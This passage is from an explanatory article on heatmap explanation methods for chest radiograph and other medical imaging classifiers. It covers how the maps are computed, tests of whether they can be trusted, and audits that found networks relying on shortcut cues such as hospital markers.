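The raw score is 2 × 2 = 4, all from the bottom right cell. But Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1, so its map is identical to $A$ and is brightest in the top left cell, which contributed nothing to the score. Draelos and Carin's method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and puts the whole 4 in the bottom right. The two methods agree on networks built like CheXNet, so a user needs to know a network's final layers to tell whether the problem arises.

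### Why the map is not a second opinion

In networks that end in global average pooling, the unclipped heatmap is the raw score, minus a constant, spread over a grid. Chapagai and colleagues call it "a spatial rearrangement" of the evidence and warn against treating it as an independent measurement.

When a tool flags pneumonia, the red patch over the lung comes from the same grid of numbers as the flag. The raw score is the grid's mean plus a constant, $b_c$. If the score exceeds $b_c$, the mean is above zero, so at least one cell must be above zero and the heatmap has a hot spot. A radiologist who raises the estimate once for the flag and again because there is a patch has counted the same sum twice, an easy mistake to make because the patch feels like a second positive test.

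The position of the patch adds information that the raw score lacks. A raw score of 0.75 could come from a cell over the lung or from one over a marker in the corner of the film, and a radiologist has good reason to discount a flag based on the marker. A patch over the lung is less helpful for judging a flag, because the evidence behind a false flag usually lies in the chest too. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether position helped to identify wrong flags and found that it added almost nothing to the network's own confidence.

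### From 49 numbers to a coloured overlay

The 7-by-7 grid is coarse. On a chest film 35 cm wide and 43 cm high, each cell covers about 5 by 6 cm, so a 1 cm nodule takes up a small part of one cell. Chapagai and colleagues used larger images, 320 pixels on each side, and still had only a 10-by-10 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that even a 14-by-14 grid was too coarse to capture the thin frames of bicycles in photographs. The fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung probably poses the same problem.

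A cell's position is also less exact than it looks on the grid. Each layer of filters combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so a cell in the last layer depends on a much larger part of the radiograph than the square beneath it. Something outside the marked square may have produced the high value.

Next, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Selvaraju's and Chapagai's groups both used bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. Between a cell of 1 and a neighbour of 0, the values fall steadily, reaching 0.5 halfway. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, 49 calculated numbers become 50,176 displayed ones. A single cell with a high value becomes a blurry patch up to 10 by 12 cm across on the film, and its rounded edge can look like the outline of a lesion, although the network calculated no detail that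 fine. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, warn that people may overinterpret such patches.

The last step is to colour the map. Grad-CAM maps are usually rescaled after clipping to run from 0 to 1, so the highest cell gets the hottest colour whatever its original value. If the 2 in the tiny network's second feature map were 10, the raw score would fall from 0.75 to −0.25, and the final score $p_c$ from 0.68 to 0.44. The displayed map would not change, because clipping removes the negative cell and rescaling sets the positive one to 1 in both cases. Red marks the highest value in one image for one finding, so it cannot be compared with red on another patient's map.

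The meaning of blue is even less consistent. On a clipped map in the usual rainbow colours, blue marks a value near zero, which may have been negative before clipping. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) write in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* that blue typically marks evidence against the finding on maps that keep negative values. One figure by Selvaraju and colleagues shows supporting evidence in red in its Grad-CAM panels and in blue in its occlusion panels.

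A box around the suspicious region can come from the same grid as a coloured patch, even though it looks more exact. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch, which left out any smaller, separate patches. Selvaraju and colleagues used a cutoff of 15 per cent. A lower cutoff produces a larger box from the same numbers.

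### Other ways to divide a score

Other methods trace the score back to pixels or regions of the image, and their costs differ widely.

| Method | Question | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | Where in the last feature maps does the raw score come from? | One forward pass |
| Grad-CAM | The same, for a wider range of networks | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
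| Input gradients | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel add, compared with a blank image? | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | What share does each pixel get if every layer passes the score back to its inputs? | One forward and one backward pass |
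| Occlusion | How far does the score fall when something covers this patch? | One forward pass per position, so 196 on a 224-pixel image in steps of 16 pixels |
| LIME | Which regions best predict the score when others are greyed out at random? | About 1,000 forward passes |
| SHAP | What does each region add on average, over every order of revealing the regions? | With plain sampling, samples times regions, so 5,000 passes for 100 samples and 50 regions |

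Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that none of these methods is free of assumptions. Each requires a choice about, for example, what an absent pixel looks like. These choices hardly matter for a plain weighted sum. If "absent" means zero, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, occlusion and SHAP would all assign 1 to the tiny network's top left cell and −0.25 to its bottom right cell. The methods give different results in the layers below, where clipping and pooling make a pixel's effect depend on the other pixels.

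**Input gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the raw score for every pixel of the image $I$ and displayed its size:

$$G_{ij}=\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|.$$

The absolute value of the gradient doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. The gradient also measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the pixel, which can be quite different from how much the pixel contributes to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a dense consolidation might look blank on a gradient map if making it slightly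 denser would no longer affect the score.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to start from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, fade in the real image $x$ step by step, and average the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

where $F$ is the network's output. In the flat example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives 1, the full rise in the output. The values over all pixels always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

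The choice of baseline matters in radiology because each pixel's score is multiplied by its difference from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a pneumothorax score zero even if the network relied on them.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output and pass it back one layer at a time, giving each input a share in proportion to what it supplied. If unit $i$ has value $a_i$ and feeds unit $k$ through weight $w_{ik}$, its relevance is

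$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k.$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Pixels with positive relevance count for the finding, and those with negative relevance count against it. Bach and colleagues present the method as a set of constraints that several formulas can meet, so "relevance propagation" does not specify a single map. The formula above also fails when the denominator is zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a version that adds 1 to the absolute value of the denominator in the final layer. In the tiny network, this would reduce the total relevance from 0.75 to about 0.32. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every image can get different relevance maps if their internal computations differ.

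In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) computed occlusion heatmaps by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but the label depended most on the wheel, so strong activity in the network does not show which part of an image determined the label.

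Occlusion is easy to understand, and Singh and colleagues treat it as the benchmark for other methods. However, covering one pixel at a time can take hours per image. The altered images are also unnatural, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop only because the network wasn't trained on similar images. A grey square over dark lung might even resemble an opacity. If pneumonia affects both lungs, covering either one may barely change the score, so neither appears important.

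**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cover many regions at once. Their software divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random sets of them, and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum $g$ to the network's outputs $f$ by minimizing

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,$$

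where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists which superpixels are still visible in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The superpixels with the largest positive weights in $g$ become the marked regions. The software's defaults, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. In 2016 one photograph took around ten minutes. Computers are faster now, but Chapagai and colleagues still ran LIME and SHAP on no more than 500 radiographs per site because of the expense.

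The fitted sum may describe the network badly, even for images close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can estimate how well the sum fits and show this to the user. The division into superpixels also matters because it determines which shapes LIME can mark, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) stresses. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise can change the superpixels and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. It also criticises how superpixels divide images with partly covered objects. Both problems may affect chest radiographs, which are noisy and full of overlapping structures.

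**SHAP.** *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. With $n$ regions, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in set $S$ are visible, region $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Fifty regions have about a million billion subsets, so in practice the software evaluates only a sample of them. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. The software must also fill each hidden region, either with content from other images regardless of what surrounds it, or only with content that fits the visible part. Sarpong and Commey show that these two methods generally agree only if the regions vary independently, which neighbouring parts of a chest do not.

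Even methods that account for the whole score can divide it differently among the inputs. Suppose an output equals the smaller of two inputs, so both have to be present. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits all of that rise to the first input, which was the limiting one, while the Shapley value credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". A radiologist may therefore see two different maps for the same flag even though neither program has a bug. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists not to choose between widely differing maps by picking the one that fits their own impression, and suggests checking validation data and raising the discrepancy with the vendor.

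### What a heatmap cannot express

A class activation map adds 1,024 feature maps together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The 4 in the tiny network's top left cell came from one feature map, but a hundred small contributions could have added up to the same number. Software could list the contributions separately, but the feature maps have no labels describing what they detect.

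A red patch over the right lower lung could therefore mean that the network responded to consolidation, a skin fold, a monitoring wire, or something else in the same area. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a map that marks a bird's beak without showing whether the network had learned "beak" or merely "bright area". Finer maps sometimes provide a clue. On a photograph of a retina, integrated gradients gave positive values to the rims of lesions and negative values to their interiors. Sundararajan and colleagues had to interpret this pattern themselves, and inferred that the network was using the boundary.

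Some reasons for a network's output have no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a network that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no set of marked regions can explain. A network could similarly rely on the overall greyness of films from a portable X-ray machine. Other reasons involve a comparison. Radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by its width relative to the chest, and a heatmap that colours the heart cannot show that ratio. A heatmap also cannot distinguish a sign that is present from one that is missing, such as the lung markings that disappear in a pneumothorax.

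Knowing which feature raised the score would not explain why that feature should indicate disease. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference and support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Counterfactual images and prototypes give the radiologist more than a location to examine.

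## Tests of whether heatmaps can be trusted

Researchers have used four main tests of whether heatmaps can be trusted. They scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, compare the map with radiologists' outlines of the disease, hide the marked pixels to see whether the network's score falls, and check whether the maps for wrong flags differ from those for correct ones.

These tests measure different properties, and a map can do well on one and badly on another. Most published tests measure the first three. A radiologist deciding whether to believe a flag mainly needs to know whether the map helps to tell wrong flags from correct ones.

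### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed. The maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the image, hardly changed, and neither did those from a combination of it with Grad-CAM. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to these unchanging maps.

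"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled ones. It argues that if the map stays the same, it cannot explain how the images relate to their labels. For CT scans, the shuffled labels would be diagnoses assigned at random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the object remained visible after several of the network's layers were scrambled, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. Anyone judging the map by eye would miss this failure if the display left out the signs.

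Whether a method passes depends on how researchers set up the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. It also passed in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), in which Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on two collections of chest radiographs. A method passed their test if the scrambled map resembled the original no more than the maps of two random images resembled each other.

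Grad-CAM passed in both the 2018 and the 2020 study. On a network built like CheXNet it could hardly fail, because the method uses the last layer's weights directly to compute the map. When Chapagai and colleagues scrambled only the last layer of such a network, the maps from before and after had an average correlation of 0.03. A pass shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but the network may have learned the wrong thing.

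### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The simplest measure of localization is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside a radiologist's outline of the finding. Overlap is stricter, since it divides the area the map and outline share by the total area they cover.

Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines of pneumothorax in their training and validation images into a single picture, then used it for every test image as a baseline for the heatmaps. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this picture scored 0.142. Four of the eight heatmap methods did significantly worse, and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it. Only XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, did significantly better, at 0.224, but it had failed the weight-scrambling test. A network trained on the outlines scored 0.404, and Arun and colleagues recommend such networks when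 the aim is to locate an abnormality.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group marked the same images. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven heatmap methods, but its hit rate (how often the hottest point fell inside the reference outline) was on average 29.4 per cent lower than the second group's, and 65.9 per cent lower for lung lesions. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. High accuracy did not guarantee good localization, since the network's AUROC for tubes and other support devices was 0.969 but the hit rate was only 35.7 per cent. For atelectasis and consolidation, however, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped the reference outlines more than the second group's markings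 did.

Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. On 520 findings in radiographs from Stanford, the Grad-CAM peak of their convolutional network fell inside the outline of the finding in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists who marked a single point. For a vision transformer trained on the same images, the figure was 38.1 per cent. Results for the convolutional network ranged from 96.4 per cent for enlarged hearts at the training hospital to 5.3 per cent for thickened pleura (the lining of the lung) in Hanoi.

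The figure for enlarged hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box from each heatmap, then moved it, without changing its size, to the image centre, a random place or a shifted position. These moved boxes served as controls, and the best of them scored perfectly for enlarged hearts. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the controls on only two to four of seven findings in one collection and two of eight in another. The test is feasible, since three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings.

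A low hit rate can mean that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that it correctly shows the network used something other than the disease. Saporta and colleagues point out that localization scores cannot distinguish between these two causes.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested heatmaps from three convolutional networks on 1,345 mammogram views with cancers. Grad-CAM heatmaps peaked on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44 per cent of views of dense breasts and 58 per cent of the others. Differences between the cases accounted for about half of this gap, chiefly because more of the cancers in dense breasts appeared as clusters of tiny calcium specks, which all the methods tested located poorly. The remaining gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

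Jaheen then digitally filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue, measured how far the score fell, and subtracted the average fall when areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast were filled in. This calculation did not use the heatmaps. The scores depended less on the cancer in dense breasts, so some of the "bad" maps there probably represented the network accurately. The images were digitized films, and each showed a lesion that a radiologist had already found, so the study did not test cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

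### Hiding the marked pixels

A heatmap is faithful if it marks the parts of the image the network used, and plausible if it looks sensible to a radiologist. Comparing heatmaps with outlines mostly tests plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers alter the image and measure how the network's score changes.

In a deletion test, the software hides the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on, recording the score each time. It then repeats the process starting with the lowest-ranked pixels. If the scores after step $i$ are $q_i^{\text{top}}$ and $q_i^{\text{bottom}}$, one common summary over $m$ steps is

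$$DS=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{bottom}}-q_i^{\text{top}}\right).$$

Suppose the score falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The summary is the average difference between the two, (0.4 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.3. A value near zero means the map's ranking made almost no difference. An insertion test instead reveals pixels on a blank or blurred image in the map's order and measures how quickly the score rises.

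The class activation map passes this kind of test exactly when cells are removed from the last feature maps. Setting the same cell to zero in every feature map lowers the raw score by that cell's value on the activation map, divided by the number of cells. In the tiny network with a raw score of 0.75, removing the top left cell lowers the score by 4/4 = 1, to −0.25. Hiding pixels in the radiograph is a harder test because each cell also depends on pixels outside its own square.

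*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared heatmap methods on breast MRI and found that their ranking depended on what replaced the hidden pixels, whether the test used deletion or insertion, and how much of the image it covered. Grad-CAM did best in deletion over the whole image, but another method looked stronger when only the hottest regions counted. A single score of this kind from a vendor is therefore rather weak evidence that its heatmaps are faithful.

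*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested heatmaps with both localization and hiding. Most of the models were vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. The audit compared the heatmaps with radiologists' boxes, with finer outlines, and with the effect of covering each small patch of the radiograph in turn. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these three tests. For the three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, patches with a larger effect when covered tended to be slightly cooler on the map (correlations between −0.05 and −0.17).

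LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but this is weak evidence that its heatmaps were more faithful, because 99.1 per cent of its answers stayed the same without the image. Covering patches of the image barely affected the model's output, so there was almost no effect for a heatmap to show.

Two convolutional classifiers trained on chest radiographs served as controls, and Sadanandan and Behzadan state that both passed all three parts. This supports the view that Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network carry information about the network. But to pass, a map only had to do better than chance. The hottest point of one classifier's maps fell inside the radiologist's outline in 37.5 per cent of cases, lower than the best figures for MedGemma. When the software revealed pixels in the order those maps ranked them, the area under the score curve was 0.690, compared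 with 0.666 for a random order.

### Better-looking maps

If radiologists dislike heatmaps that miss the lesion, developers could train networks to produce tidier ones. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tried a training method that rewards a network for producing consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. They used 3,064 MRI slices of brain tumours from 233 patients and did not show the network any tumour outlines during training.

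| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved on both measures, but the three tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. Earlier work had shown that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this collection from the image outside the tumour. The heatmap could therefore highlight the tumour more while the network still used the surroundings, which would make the map more reassuring but no more accurate. The experiment used one network design and one random seed, so it shows that localization can improve without a consistent improvement in faithfulness, but not how often this happens.

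The conflict is sharper in Qiu, where one method multiplies the class activation map by a second map showing how unusual each patch is compared with the same position in 1,000 other radiographs. Boxes from the combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes than those from class activation maps or Grad-CAM, but the combined map agreed least of the three with the effect of covering patches. That makes sense because the second map comes from a different network and has no influence on the score.

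Radiologists can judge the maps harshly even when the network is accurate. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a network that detects a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI. The network classified about 95 per cent of images correctly, but its maps did poorly on the computational tests. On the five images for which a senior radiologist had outlined the disease, an average of 30 per cent of the heat fell inside the outline. The deletion summary was 0.002, so blurring the hottest pixels first had, on average, about the same effect as blurring the coolest first.

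Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience then marked the five images themselves and commented on the maps. They complained of highlighting outside the relevant muscles and of patches that were "too generic", though some praised one map for separating healthy from diseased muscle. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the results without maps, so it is unclear how much of the distrust the maps caused.

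The radiologists' markings also differed greatly. On one image, the share of heat inside the marked area ranged from zero to 83.5 per cent, depending on whose marking was the reference. A localization score based on five images and one senior radiologist's outlines therefore depends heavily on the choice of radiologist.

### Warning of wrong flags

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can warn of individual errors across hospitals, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They trained two models, a vision transformer and a convolutional network with CheXNet's 121-layer design, on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering up to twelve findings per radiograph. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the models flagged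 were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

To score automatically how sensible each of thousands of maps looked, they divided the share of heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 55 per cent of the image and receives 88 per cent of the heat, the score is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives a score of 1. The median score for the convolutional network's flags was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, whether the flags were correct or wrong.

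They compared this number with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between the score and the threshold for flagging. The AUROCs in the table show how well each measure ranks correct flags above wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 means the measure gives no warning of a wrong flag. The last column shows the effect of adding the map to a detector that already used confidence and how closely the scores for the radiograph and its mirror image agreed. The researchers fitted this detector on separate NIH patients, as a manufacturer would before selling a product.

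| Test site (convolutional network) | Wrong flags | AUROC, map alone | AUROC, confidence alone | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 226 of 480 | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 656 of 1,160 | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the largest change was +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

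The map carried some information in Hanoi, but adding it made the convolutional network's detector worse. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector had learned to treat a sensible-looking map as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such maps more often accompanied correct flags. LIME and SHAP shifted in the same direction, which suggests that Grad-CAM was not the cause.

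Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Heat for an enlarged heart, for example, is naturally concentrated on the chest. If most heart flags are right at one hospital and wrong at another, concentrated heat will seem to predict correct flags at the first and errors at the second, even if it does not distinguish right heart flags from wrong ones at either. Within single findings, the map's typical AUROC was close to chance at both sites (0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi). Differences in label quality and X-ray views may also have contributed. Even with the detector refitted on local cases, the map did not significantly improve the detection of wrong flags at any site, although it helped somewhat with missed findings at Stanford and in Hanoi.

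A heatmap can be faithful to the network's score and still not reveal that the score is wrong. Suppose two patients receive the same pneumonia score, and both maps highlight one patch over the right lower lung. One patient has consolidation there, and the other has a vessel crossing a rib. Hiding the patch makes both scores drop sharply, so both maps are faithful. But they look the same, so a radiologist cannot tell from them which patient has pneumonia. To catch an error, a map would have to differ according to whether the patient has the disease.

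A faithful heatmap would show when the convolutional network had flagged a film because of a marker in its corner, but such flags may be rare. For fewer than 3 per cent of the network's flags, the heatmap was less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be.

However, the measure is crude because it counts a patch over the wrong lung as heat on the chest, a mistake a radiologist would notice at once. A radiologist might also follow the patch to the vessel and recognize it. The map would then have helped by directing attention, though the radiologist's own reading would have caught the error. Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers, so their result applies to automatic checks and to the general impression that a map looks right. Reader experiments are needed to determine whether heatmaps improve radiologists' decisions.

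The network's confidence was only modestly useful for identifying correct flags, but it was better than the heatmap. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half whose heatmaps showed the most heat on the chest reduced it to 50.3 per cent. At the NIH, selecting flags by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping them all.

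Some of the errors came from thresholds that did not suit the new hospital. The convolutional network detected 42.4 per cent of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at the NIH and only 0.8 per cent at Stanford, although it ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUROC of 0.83. A heatmap beside each flag would not have revealed this problem, because the missed patients had no flag. Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to use their labelled local cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores instead of calibrating a heatmap-based check.

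## Audits that found networks using the wrong cues

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Training does not distinguish shortcuts from signs of disease. If films from a hospital with many pneumonia patients show a metal letter in the corner, using the letter lowers the network's error, just as using fluid in the lungs does.

### How a marker comes to predict pneumonia

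Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 radiographs. At hospital A, 34 per cent of the films show pneumonia and every film has a marker. At hospital B, 1 per cent show pneumonia and no film has the marker. A simple rule ignores the lungs and flags every film that has the marker. The table gives the rule's results on these films and after two changes in prevalence.

| | Hospital A: pneumonia / none | Hospital B: pneumonia / none | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
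|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original films | 340 / 660 | 10 / 990 | 97% | 60% | 0.79 |
| Equal prevalence | 100 / 900 | 100 / 900 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Prevalence reversed | 10 / 990 | 340 / 660 | 3% | 40% | 0.21 |

Developers who held back some of the original films for testing would also get an AUROC of about 0.79, because the marker has the same link to pneumonia in those films. A larger test set from the same two hospitals would only make that estimate more precise.

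A real network would use the lungs as well. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the best possible score $p$ for lungs with appearance $x$ at hospital $h$, where the prevalence is $\pi_h$, follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}+\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{pneumonia})}{P(x\mid\text{no pneumonia})}.$$

The marker identifies the hospital, so it adds log(0.34/0.66) − log(0.01/0.99), or about 3.9, to the raw score. Two patients with identical lungs could then score 5 per cent at hospital B and 73 per cent at hospital A, and both scores would be correct. But at a third hospital that uses the marker and has a prevalence of 1 per cent, a patient with the same lungs would still score 73 per cent when the correct figure is 5 per cent.

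Even at hospital A, a radiologist could count the same information twice. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia because it is common on the patient's ward should not raise their estimate of its probability again in response to a flag that depends heavily on the ward's marker.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share of films labelled positive for pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, but its labelling was also more liberal, counting a film as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

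A network with CheXNet's design, trained on films from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where the source of the films could not help rank them, the network's AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for networks trained on each hospital separately.

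The 0.931 was badly inflated and would have misled a buyer in Indiana, where the network scored 0.815. That was still higher than the 0.756 and 0.725 that the single-hospital networks scored there.

To test whether prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent overall. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

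| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, new films from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network appeared to perform better on films from the hospitals used to train it when a film's hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. The decline in its performance on films from Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

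The group trained another network to identify the hospital each film came from, which it did correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of Mount Sinai and NIH films. Its class activation maps, a type of heatmap, highlighted the image corners and a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because an average of 36 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95 per cent certainty. The maps explain only the hospital network, and the evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue comes from the prevalence experiment.

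A network can use the wrong cues even when it is trained and tested at a single hospital. One network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent), so a network could use the department as a cue for the disease. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Zech's group noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

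### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks on COVID-19 chest X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near "worst-case confounding", because a network can get every answer right by recognizing the source. They built a dataset of this kind from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in publications, and 112,120 NIH X-rays. They also built a second dataset in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

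Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on images from that dataset and poorly on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The same drop appeared with simpler networks and in a test that counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The latter result makes it unlikely that the networks failed merely because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

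The external test showed that something was wrong but not which cues were responsible. To find them, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the letters showing left and right, the image edges or the diaphragm. They then trained generative networks to turn negative films into ones resembling the COVID-19 films, and the reverse. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different letters and borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably gave these images the opposite label. Because the lungs and letters had changed together, that result could not show how much each mattered.

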